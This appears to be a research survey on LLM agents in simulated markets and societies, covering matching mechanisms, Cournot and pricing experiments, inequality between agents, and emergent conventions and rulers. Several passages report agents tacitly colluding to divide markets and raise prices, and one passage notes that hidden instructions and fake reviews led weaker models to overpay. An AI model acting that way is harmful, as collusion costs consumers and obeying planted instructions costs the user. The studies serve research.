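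The other three mechanisms put more weight on efficiency. Random serial dictatorship lets students choose in a random order. Top trading cycles lets them swap the priorities they hold at different schools. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels claims that block other students without helping the student who holds them, then runs the procedure again.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof in theory? | What the agents did |
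|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Mostly honest; at least 86% of matches stable in every setting |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99% to 100% honest; at least 99% of matches efficient in every setting |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Gemini mostly 70% to 90% honest; under half of matches efficient in some job-market settings |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | Fairly honest; usually 60% to 100% of matches efficient |
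| Boston | No | Frequent misreporting, often to the agent's advantage |

Deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship kept their expected properties almost completely, but top trading cycles did not. Free negotiation was usually worse. When the program paired negotiators at random, at most 60% of matches were stable and at most 46% were efficient in any setting. Agents did better when they chose whom to talk to, and in a few settings nearly every match was stable.

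The agents also reported their preferences truthfully more often than people did. In the settings that Hoshino and colleagues compared with a human experiment, 95% of agents were truthful under deferred acceptance, against about 55% of people. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, the figures were 87% and about 70%. Theory predicts more truthful reporting under deferred acceptance, because it is strategy-proof and the efficiency-adjusted version isn't. The agents fit that prediction, but people were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted version.

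The agents may have encountered the theory in training, since they named the mechanisms and mentioned that honesty was the best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts did neither. A well-documented mechanism therefore has an advantage with these agents over a newly invented one. These mechanisms are also easier for agents than the double auction, because honesty is the best choice whatever the others do, while a trader in a double auction has to guess how long to hold out for a better price.

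### Dividing a market without an agreement

A seller who holds out for a high price can make a market slower and less competitive. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder.

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied collusion in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can earn more by changing only its own output. The original experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now old, and a revision used six other models from 2024 and 2025.

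Two agents running on the same model each managed a firm that could make two products. If the firms together produced Q units of a product, its price was 100 − Q/2. In the main version, one firm could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The agents could not communicate. They saw prices and their own results for up to 15 past rounds, and a run lasted 50 rounds. These numbers are enough to calculate what the firms gain by dividing the market:

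| | Nash equilibrium | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Consumers' surplus, relative to Nash | 1 | 0.67 |

In the run that Lin and colleagues highlight, GPT-4.1 agents divided the market completely, and consumer surplus fell to 0.726 of the Nash level. That corresponds to about 62 units of each product at a price of about 69, close to full monopoly.

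Lin and colleagues stress that agents stayed out of a market once they had left it, although returning would have been more profitable in the short run. They infer that the agents expected retaliation. But the extra profit was small, since a firm that re-entered would have made at most 200 more in that round, on top of 1,800. The agents were also told in their prompt that producing very little "or even none" of a product might be justified, especially at high cost. This is half of the strategy the experiment was meant to discover.

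A run with costs of 49 and 50 is better evidence, because the GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market when re-entry would have added about 300, or 23%, to a profit of 1,300.

Later work confirms that the outcome is common but not universal. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, ran the Cournot game 90 times without any rules against collusion, using three newer models alone and in mixed pairs. Half of the runs reached their most severe level of market division, and 11% showed only a mild form. (They also tested enforced rules, which reduced it.)

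### Collusion or incompetence?

Struski and colleagues raise an objection to this line of research. Economists treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion because they assume that honest competitors would reach it. If language-model agents don't reach it even in a double auction with 22 traders, a high price may only mean that they are bad at competing.

One reply is to test the same agents against opponents that can't collude. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had agents choose both output and investment. The agents competed well against a firm that always played the Nash strategy and against one that chose its best response to the last round. When they played each other, they cut output and raised the price. Their investment decisions, which affected only their own costs, stayed closer to the optimum than their output decisions did.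 These results are hard to explain by incompetence alone. The size of the effect is less clear, because prices were up to 200% above the Nash level (three times that level) according to the abstract, but up to 200% of it (twice that level) according to the main text.

Another response is to limit what the agents can see and how often they update their pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms selling an identical product, where the cheaper firm takes every customer and competition should drive the price down almost to cost. Agents kept prices high when they set a new price each period and saw the full record of both firms' prices. Prices fell to near the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods.

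Further runs with differentiated products pointed to information as the main cause of high prices. Prices stayed high when agents chose a probability for each possible price instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history lowered prices much more. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely. But with full records, 96% to 99% of the agents' written notes discussed the rival's behaviour, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and no rival prices.

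In one run, an agent quickly exploited a predictable rival. The rival raised its price one step after a period with any sales and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period, the agent matched the rival's price exactly. The two split the customers, so the rival kept making sales and raising its price, and by period 21 both had reached the maximum.

How much agents profit from collusion also depends on the model. Jun Yeong Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in a market for 200 periods, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In markets where all the firms used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24% and GPT agents none. The GPT agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove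 customers away. Judged by price alone, these agents would have looked the most collusive, although their high prices were a mistake.

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between agents generally weaken collusion, but that a difference in model size can strengthen it, with the larger model setting a high price and the smaller one following. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged a few cents less and took its customers.

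### Heavy tails without traders

Economic theory supplies a benchmark for these experiments. It usually doesn't supply one for simulations of whole economies, so researchers instead check whether the output has the same statistical regularities as real data. In financial markets, the usual regularities are heavy tails and volatility clustering, and Fan and colleagues checked for both in AIvilization.

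Heavy tails and volatility clustering are easy to produce, even without traders, goods or decisions. Suppose daily price changes follow a bell curve, but on one day in ten they are typically three times as large. The excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is then 5.3, within the usual range for stock indices. If the turbulent days come in runs, volatility also clusters. In AIvilization, price changes for fish were also heavy-tailed, although the price hardly moved.

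Failing to reproduce a regularity of this kind can rule a model out, but many mechanisms can produce the same regularity, so a match is weak evidence for any one of them. A stronger test is to change a cause and check whether the right effect follows. In the double auction of Struski and colleagues, raising every buyer's value by 50 cents should move the price from $2.00 to $2.25 and the number of trades from six to seven. Agents that only copied earlier prices would fail this test, even if their prices had looked perfect before the change. The Pokhara town has a realistic wealth Gini but fails a similar test, because a tourism boom did not raise wages.

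Few simulated economies have been tested this way. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in a survey of the field, *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, that systems with validated economic mechanisms are still rare.

### From EconAgent to EconSimulacra

EconAgent, a 2024 simulation of work and consumption, was an early attempt to model a whole economy. Its simulated households never talk to each other, but their decisions change the state of the economy, which affects everyone's next decision. Its designers reported that it reproduced textbook regularities such as the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is low. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), which discusses EconAgent among other systems, cautions that patterns emerging in a simulation are not evidence of real-world causes unless researchers calibrate the simulation against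 observations.

Besides rerunning EconAgent, *Shachi* simulated how markets would react to a rise in US tariffs. The simulated market moved in the same direction as the real one. This is a weak test, because a random guess would get the direction right half the time.

Later systems connect the economy to other parts of life. In *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), 30 household agents move around a small map, shop, eat, sleep and post on a social network. Coded rules turn their recent experiences into stress levels for hunger, tiredness, money, sleep and crowding, and the language model receives these levels when it chooses what an agent does. A crowded restaurant can therefore affect what an agent later posts, and the posts can affect where others eat.

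Hashimoto and colleagues ran a nine-day simulation in which a pizza restaurant offered a 40% discount for three days. They compared daily pizza sales with the number of posts mentioning pizza. Research on real cities had found that online attention brings in customers, but with diminishing returns as places fill up. The simulation produced the same pattern with all four language models tested. When the researchers replaced the agents' stress levels with the raw record of their experiences, the diminishing returns disappeared.

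Removing a mechanism to see whether the pattern disappears is the right kind of experiment, and few of these simulations include one. But the stress rules already make crowding unpleasant, so the designers supplied much of the reason for the curve to flatten. With two of the four models, posts and sales were more closely related without the stress levels than with them, which is odd because the stress levels were meant to connect the two. The discount also gives agents a reason both to buy pizza and to post about it, so sales and posts could rise together even if no agent chose a restaurant because of something it read.

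## Do agents with stronger models or better information end up richer?

In most of the towns and markets described so far, all the agents in a run used the same model, so none could get richer than the others by having a better one. Agents outside the laboratory differ much more. One person's agent may run on the best model available with a large budget for reasoning, while another's runs on a small model that fits on a phone.

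*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts these differences into three kinds: whether a person has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability and access to tools and data. Money can buy most of this. Because an agent acts for its user, the user usually bears its losses.

### How a small edge grows

Suppose two agents start with 100 coins each, and one earns 2% a round while the other earns 3%. After ten rounds, the second is 10% richer. After 200 rounds, the first has about 5,250 coins and the second about 36,900, or 7 times as many. If they had instead earned a flat 2 and 3 coins a round, they would have 500 and 700, and the second would have 1.4 times as many.

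The effect of a better model or better information on an agent's wealth depends heavily on whether the gains add or multiply. They multiply when the agent reinvests what it has won, as a trader or gambler does.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested this in a betting market with three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Three coin flips decided each round's outcome, and every agent saw a reading of the same flip. One agent's reading was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time, and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. All bets went into a pool, and the agents that had bet on the correct outcome split it in proportion to their stakes.

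After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect reading held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. (The paper's abstract gives four of five, but that is the number of runs in which all three agents finished in order of their information. In the fifth, the two others tied at zero.)

Theory predicts a result this extreme. Suppose each agent divides its money among the outcomes in proportion to how likely it thinks they are, a strategy that John Kelly analysed in 1956. The agent whose reading is wrong 10% of the time puts 90% of its money on the outcome it sees and 10% on the opposite. Its wealth relative to that of the agent that always sees correctly is multiplied by 0.9 whenever its reading is right and by 0.1 whenever it is wrong. With four errors in 40 rounds, the ratio becomes 0.9³⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 1 to 444,000. The better-informed agent's relative lead grows by an average of about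 38% per round, a much bigger edge than one percentage point.

But the agents probably did not bet this carefully. Two of them reached zero, which cannot happen to an agent that always keeps some money on every possible outcome. An agent that stakes everything each round on a reading that is wrong 10% of the time has only a 1.5% chance of lasting 40 rounds. Overconfidence may therefore have ruined the poorly informed agents before compounding had much effect.

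A second market supports the same conclusion. Two of its three agents saw the same reading, so they should have finished equally rich. They did in two of the four runs that Qian could score. In the other two, one finished much richer than the other. Qian attributes this to all-in betting, since an agent that staked everything on a losing outcome could not recover. Agents with the same model and the same information can therefore end up in different classes by luck.

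### Information in a bargain

An agent in a betting pool can profit from what it knows by placing a bet, but in a bargain it also has to use that knowledge against the other side, and current models seem to be bad at this. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the better-informed side got the smaller share of the surplus with all five models tested. On a scale where 0 is an even split and positive numbers favour the seller, the score was between −0.17 and −0.41 when only the seller was informed, and between +0.25 and +0.36 when only the buyer was. Standard bargaining theory predicts the opposite, so Qian's result for betting shouldn't be extended to trade in general.

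### When thinking costs money

A stronger model usually costs more to run, and most agent societies leave out that cost. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made it a condition of survival. Five agents spend energy on every token they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions, which pay 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. An agent with no energy left shuts down unless another donates some. A call to the model costs

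energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

so 1,000 tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for a model of size 9. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds, and there were five runs per condition.

When each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy, the three small models survived every run, while the two larger ones shut down every time, after an average of 14 and 5 active rounds. Hansen and colleagues then removed the size penalty, setting the charge at 0.015 per token for every model. They report in the abstract that the larger models still spent more than they earned, but in their results every agent made a profit.

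Removing the penalty also made tokens much cheaper for everyone, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The last column of the table estimates the results if every model had paid 0.03 per token, the original price for small models. These estimates are half the figures in the previous column, on the assumption that the agents would have behaved the same way at that price.

| Backing model | Earned per unit spent, with size penalty | Same low price for all | Same price for all, doubled (estimate) |
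|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.34 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1.13 | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.42 | 2.76 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.38 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

At that price the larger models would again lose money, even without a size penalty, because they write more. The 9B model generated about 10,000 tokens per round at the low price, compared with 3,700 to 4,700 for the small models. It also earned the most, roughly 230 units a round, but two of the three small models kept more after paying for their tokens.

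The results show that the model that earns the most need not end up the richest. Whether it does depends on the price of thinking, which the designers set here. The results don't establish a general rule about model size, because all five models are tiny by current standards and come from different families.

The agents never donated energy when each worked for itself. When Hansen and colleagues told them to maximize the group's total, the small models gave energy to revive the large ones. Donations made up 29% of Gemma's actions, and Gemma itself shut down in two of the five runs. With this goal, no agent gained more energy than it used, so the donations mostly kept the most wasteful agents running.

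Findings from studies with bigger models differ on whether extra reasoning increases earnings. *The Price of Thought* (2026), which tested stock-picking, concludes that more reasoning can change an agent's scores and holdings without creating stable economic value. In the auctions of *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), more reasoning strongly increased profit. But the cost of running the models at higher effort varied sharply, so the agent with the highest profit may not have the most money left after paying for its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 also made more money than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite winning fewer of its auctions (67.8% to Gemini's 77.9%), because it earned $2.22 per win to Gemini's $1.83.

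### Strong and weak negotiators

In a direct negotiation, the agent with the stronger model usually does better. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had buyer and seller agents haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and homes. The buyer had a budget, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree. The models are all old, so the exact figures are out of date.

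As a baseline, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as both buyer and seller. They then replaced either the buyer or the seller with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models, and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Buyers using the weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, and sellers using them received 7% to 14% less.

Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lower profit, but their figures measure the sale price, and the percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If an item costs the seller 80 dollars and normally sells for 100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from 20 dollars to 6, a 70% drop. The average sale was about 1.4 million dollars, so the percentages mostly reflect sales of homes rather than phones.

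Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without further human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. All agents used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the markets, and in the other two each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out, 186 in total, worth just over $4,000.

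In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences are substantial. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

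Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on its sales or prices, so in this market at least, people with a weak agent couldn't make up for the weakness with tougher instructions.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. At least 20 would have had to agree for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a modest preference for Opus remains possible. Participants didn't learn which model had represented them until after the survey.

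Model strength is not the only factor in these contests. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that the split of the surplus in supply-chain bargaining also depends on which companies' models face each other. In the double auction, the smallest model came closest to the competitive outcome.

### Being first and being well placed

An agent can also win sales by being fast. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which up to 100 customer agents search for, question and pay up to 300 business agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Customer agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and the third almost never, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. The gap was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of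 the time and the third 13.3%.

Under these conditions, a business gains more from a faster server than from a better menu. This advantage comes from how the customers' agents tend to choose, so it might disappear if the software made them collect several offers first.

Customers with weaker agents also lost more to dishonest businesses. Fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions led GPT-4o and two small open models to make extra payments, but had practically no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

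An advantageous role can outweigh a better model. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents with stronger models usually gained more influence over communication. But when the prompts gave the more advantageous role to agents with weaker models, those agents gained more influence instead. The study measured influence, so it does not show whether they would also have become richer.

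### Could agent markets make people less equal?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that stronger or better-informed agents could make their users richer. They say agents will differ in ability, data, tools and budgets, and cite Zhu and colleagues for the claim that better agents get better deals for their users. Agents can also negotiate far more often than people can, and Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to lead to "high-frequency negotiation", similar to high-frequency trading in stock markets. More frequent negotiation gives unequal agents more chances to produce unequal results. If money also moves freely between agent markets and the ordinary economy, those results become differences in human wealth.

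The weak point is the inference that more dealings widen the gap. A shopper whose agent overpays by 2% loses 2% of what they spend, whether the agent makes ten large purchases or 10,000 small ones. More dealings widen the gap only if gains compound, for example because the winners reinvest them or use them to pay for a better agent.

The bargaining experiments don't show whether early gains lead to later ones. Zhu and colleagues ran separate negotiations, and Anthropic's market lasted only a week with fixed models. Anthropic also assigned the models at random, whereas outside the laboratory richer people are more likely to have the better ones. Gains do multiply in Qian's market, but it is a betting pool, so one agent can win only what others lose. Together, the experiments suggest that better agents often get better deals, but they don't test whether this increases human inequality over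 time.

These studies also don't compare people who use agents with people who bargain for themselves. Sharp and colleagues point out that cheap agents could narrow existing gaps by doing work that used to require expensive experts. Someone with a weak agent may do worse than someone with a strong one but still better than they would with no agent.

The main remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose is an auction, an idea taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. The result should pass the "envy test", meaning no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose one user spends 70 of 100 credits on computing time and another spends 60 on a dataset. The result passes if the first prefers computing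 time and 30 credits to the dataset and 40 credits, and the second prefers the reverse.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more skilfully or get more out of what they buy, and that the auction leaves out people without agents. Qian's market suggests that the advantage of better agents could be large. If both agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, an agent that starts with ten times the wealth of a perfectly informed rival, but whose reading is wrong 10% of the time, would typically lose that lead in about seven rounds. Equal starting budgets can't keep wealth equal under those conditions. Regular new credits, which Tomašev and colleagues also envisage, would help more, especially if unspent credits expired.

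The envy test also works only if people can tell when they have done badly. In Project Deal, 11 of 28 people preferred what their weaker agent got them. An auction could pass the test even if some agents regularly overpaid, because their users would see nothing to envy.

Other proposals try to make the agents themselves more equal. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", a guarantee that everyone can use an agent of decent quality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. These credentials would protect a shopper's weak agent from a merchant's strong one, but they could stop the shopper from buying from that merchant.

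## Do norms and authority arise without anyone writing them down?

Someone has to design auctions, credits and credentials, but agents might also develop institutions that nobody designed. The evidence that they do is strongest for conventions, weaker for norms, which require more of agents, and weakest for authority, which requires the most because some agents must obey others.

### Agreeing on a name

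The standard test for conventions is the naming game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests 24 agents on it, with a pool of ten letters. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each names a letter without knowing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent sees only the record of its own last five interactions. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population.

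Most pairs fail to match at first. An agent that has just matched its partner almost always repeats its letter, and one that has just failed usually switches. So a letter that gets slightly ahead produces more matches, and more agents keep choosing it. Populations running on each of four models from 2023 and 2024 settled on a single letter, and those running on three of the models did so within about 15 rounds of 24 interactions. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did populations choosing from the whole alphabet.

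Nobody chose the letter, so the convention is emergent. The designers did supply the reason to have one, by paying agents to match.

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even when agents had no preference at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3 agents picked M in 2,435 of 5,000 opening moves, slightly under half, but all 40 populations settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. They also measured how many agents it took to overturn each convention, by starting populations in full agreement on one letter and adding "committed" agents that always named the other.

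| Model | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Claude's threshold was close to that, but the evidence of bias is also weakest for Claude, since chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q on their own.

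The word "collective" is a little misleading, because a single agent also favours M, but only once it has a history to react to. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. In the mirror-image case, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent with many different histories would reveal this preference, which a test with an empty memory misses.

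Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated large populations from those records. The simulations closely matched populations of live models. Chance mattered less in larger populations. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

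That affects whether these patterns count as norms. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose that a regularity is a norm only if similar communities can end up with different versions of it, as countries drive on different sides of the road. They count the original naming game as a norm, if weakly, because different runs settled on different names. Above the critical size, every run ends the same way, so the game fails their test. By the same standard, the Llama populations fail with only 24 members, because they chose M 40 times out of 40.

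Who talks to whom also affects how easily a minority can overturn a convention. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks in which a few hubs had many more contacts than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they sat at random positions and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. A few hundred agents could thus change what thousands do through their position in the network alone.

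Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models recognise a coordination game and may be reproducing its known outcome. This could explain why populations agree. But Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in their *Reply* (2025) that it hardly explains why a few committed agents can break an agreement, or why Llama 3.1 populations dropped their agreement unprompted.

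### Giving to strangers

In the donor game, unlike in the naming game, an agent can gain by breaking the convention. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each. In every round, the program paired the agents and made one of each pair the donor. The recipient got double what the donor gave up. Roles alternated between rounds, and no two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. A donor benefited from giving only if other agents rewarded it, a mechanism known as indirect reciprocity. To make this possible, each donor saw the share of wealth the recipient had last given away, the share the receiver of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

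After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes a one-sentence strategy before joining the next generation. Each run lasts ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by average final wealth, which greatly magnifies differences in generosity. The average stays at 10 units if nobody gives, reaches about 394 if everyone always gives half, and reaches 30,720 if everyone gives everything.

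Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies became much more cooperative in three runs but not in the other two. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o societies, though it was low to begin with. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash societies, cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed.

In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society is bound to fail if its initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failed runs had the two lowest starting averages.

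It is also unclear whether Claude societies developed a norm. Generosity could rise because agents reward generous neighbours, who then survive, or just because Claude writes a slightly more generous strategy every time it revises one. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the design can't rule out the second explanation. A run that picked survivors at random would help separate the two, because selection could not cause any rise in generosity. The best evidence for a norm is that Claude societies cooperated less when donors could see only one step back instead of three, which suggests that reputation mattered.

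In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents punished in only about one encounter in 1,700, yet their societies ended up somewhat richer than without punishment. So few punishments can hardly explain the gain. The threat of punishment may explain it, or five runs may have been too few for a reliable comparison.

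All three models are long out of date, but more capable models have not reliably cooperated more. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2025 experiment with a public goods game, in which members can pay into a pot that benefits everyone. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models cooperated far less than some ordinary language models. In the Energy Society of 2026, described earlier, small models never donated when each worked for itself. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip as a possible remedy in a similar game. It argues that self-interested agents will give to strangers only if a reputation for giving makes others more likely to help them.

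### Punishing those who don't punish

Refusing to give to a miser enforces a norm and saves the enforcer money. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) notes this advantage over punishment, which usually leaves the punisher worse off, so everyone would rather somebody else did it.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) studied this problem with seven GPT-4 agents playing a game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod devised in 1986. Each agent takes a test worth about 50 points. Cheating adds 30, and all the agents learn who cheated. In a discussion afterwards, any agent can give up 20 points to take 90 from another. A cheater therefore gains on average as long as the chance of being punished once is below a third. But only the punisher loses the 20 points, while all the other agents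 benefit from the deterrent.

Axelrod's solution was a metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish cheats. Punishing a cheat loses the punisher 20 points, which is worthwhile if letting the cheat go carries more than a 22% chance of a 90-point penalty. But whoever imposes that penalty also loses points, so the same problem arises again. Axelrod's model avoided this by assuming that agents are as vengeful towards those who tolerate cheating as towards the cheats. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* points out that without this assumption, the willingness to punish those who tolerate cheating dies out.

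Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that their agents developed metanorms through discussion alone. But the enforcement they describe protected cheating, the reverse of Axelrod's case. They had prompted the agents to be bold and vengeful, with scores of 5 to 7 out of 7 for each trait. In two of ten runs, almost every agent cheated, and the group punished agents that had punished cheating, because it judged that they were disrupting order. In two other runs, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent that had attacked another cheat.

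A further experiment dropped the scores and let short personality descriptions evolve, and the highest-scoring agents passed theirs on. Cheating stayed common in one of five trials, but the cheats soon disappeared in two others. Anagnou and Salge's test checks for such variety, although the trials also started with different random personalities.

### Nine agents and a ruler

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and that they escape it by submitting to a sovereign who protects them. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLM agents also start out in conflict and then submit to a sovereign in return for protection.

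The simulated world has nine agents running on GPT-3.5, each with 2 units of food, 10 units of land and a memory of its last 30 events. Each day an agent eats 1 unit of food and can take one action. It can farm, trade, rob or donate, though no agent ever donated. Farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.

An agent that faces a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger side is slightly more likely to win. Strength varies so little that the strongest of nine agents would typically beat the weakest only about 64% of the time. If the target concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. It can never again refuse the robber anything, and in return it expects protection from others. If a superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates become that agent's subordinates too.

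In all four of Dai and colleagues' runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under one ruler. This took 21 days in the run they show in detail. They also compared behaviour before and after that point across 85 runs, most of them with altered settings.

| Share of all actions | Before there was one ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the target resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
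| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Dai and colleagues report peace and growing trade under a common power, as Hobbes predicted. Some of the peace follows from the simulation's rules, since subordinates can't resist their ruler. Trade grew only because agents made more offers. They accepted about 33% of offers before there was a ruler and 30% afterwards, which doesn't suggest that they trusted each other more.

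Memory had the clearest effect on how soon a ruler emerged. Agents with longer memories submitted sooner, apparently because they could recall more defeats, though memory length accounted for only about 15% of the variation in timing. The paper is inconsistent about agents that remembered only the latest events. In one passage the process took over 90 days on average, and in another it did not finish. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it gained or lost a superior lengthened the process from 21 days to 36. Populations of 5 and 15 behaved much like the standard population of nine.

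Most changes to the prompts also made little difference, including changes to the scores for aggressiveness and covetousness. The covetousness result is unsurprising because the prompt describes a scale from 1.1 to 1.6, but the program drew scores from a distribution so wide that only about 4% would fall in that range.

The most revealing test varied top-p, a setting that restricts a language model to its more probable words. The standard runs used the maximum of 1, which allows every word. Lower values delayed or prevented the emergence of a ruler, and at 0.5 agents did nothing but rob and resist. Dai and colleagues say they wrote the prompts so that the most probable answer would also be the most rational. If so, the more rational agents kept fighting and submission depended on less probable answers, contrary to Hobbes's view that reason leads people out of war.

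### How much of the ruler was in the rules

The only lasting political change the program allows is for an agent to submit to another. Subordinates can't leave and groups can't split, so each submission leaves one fewer independent leader, and after eight submissions one ruler remains. This outcome is inevitable as long as leaders sometimes rob each other and sometimes give in.

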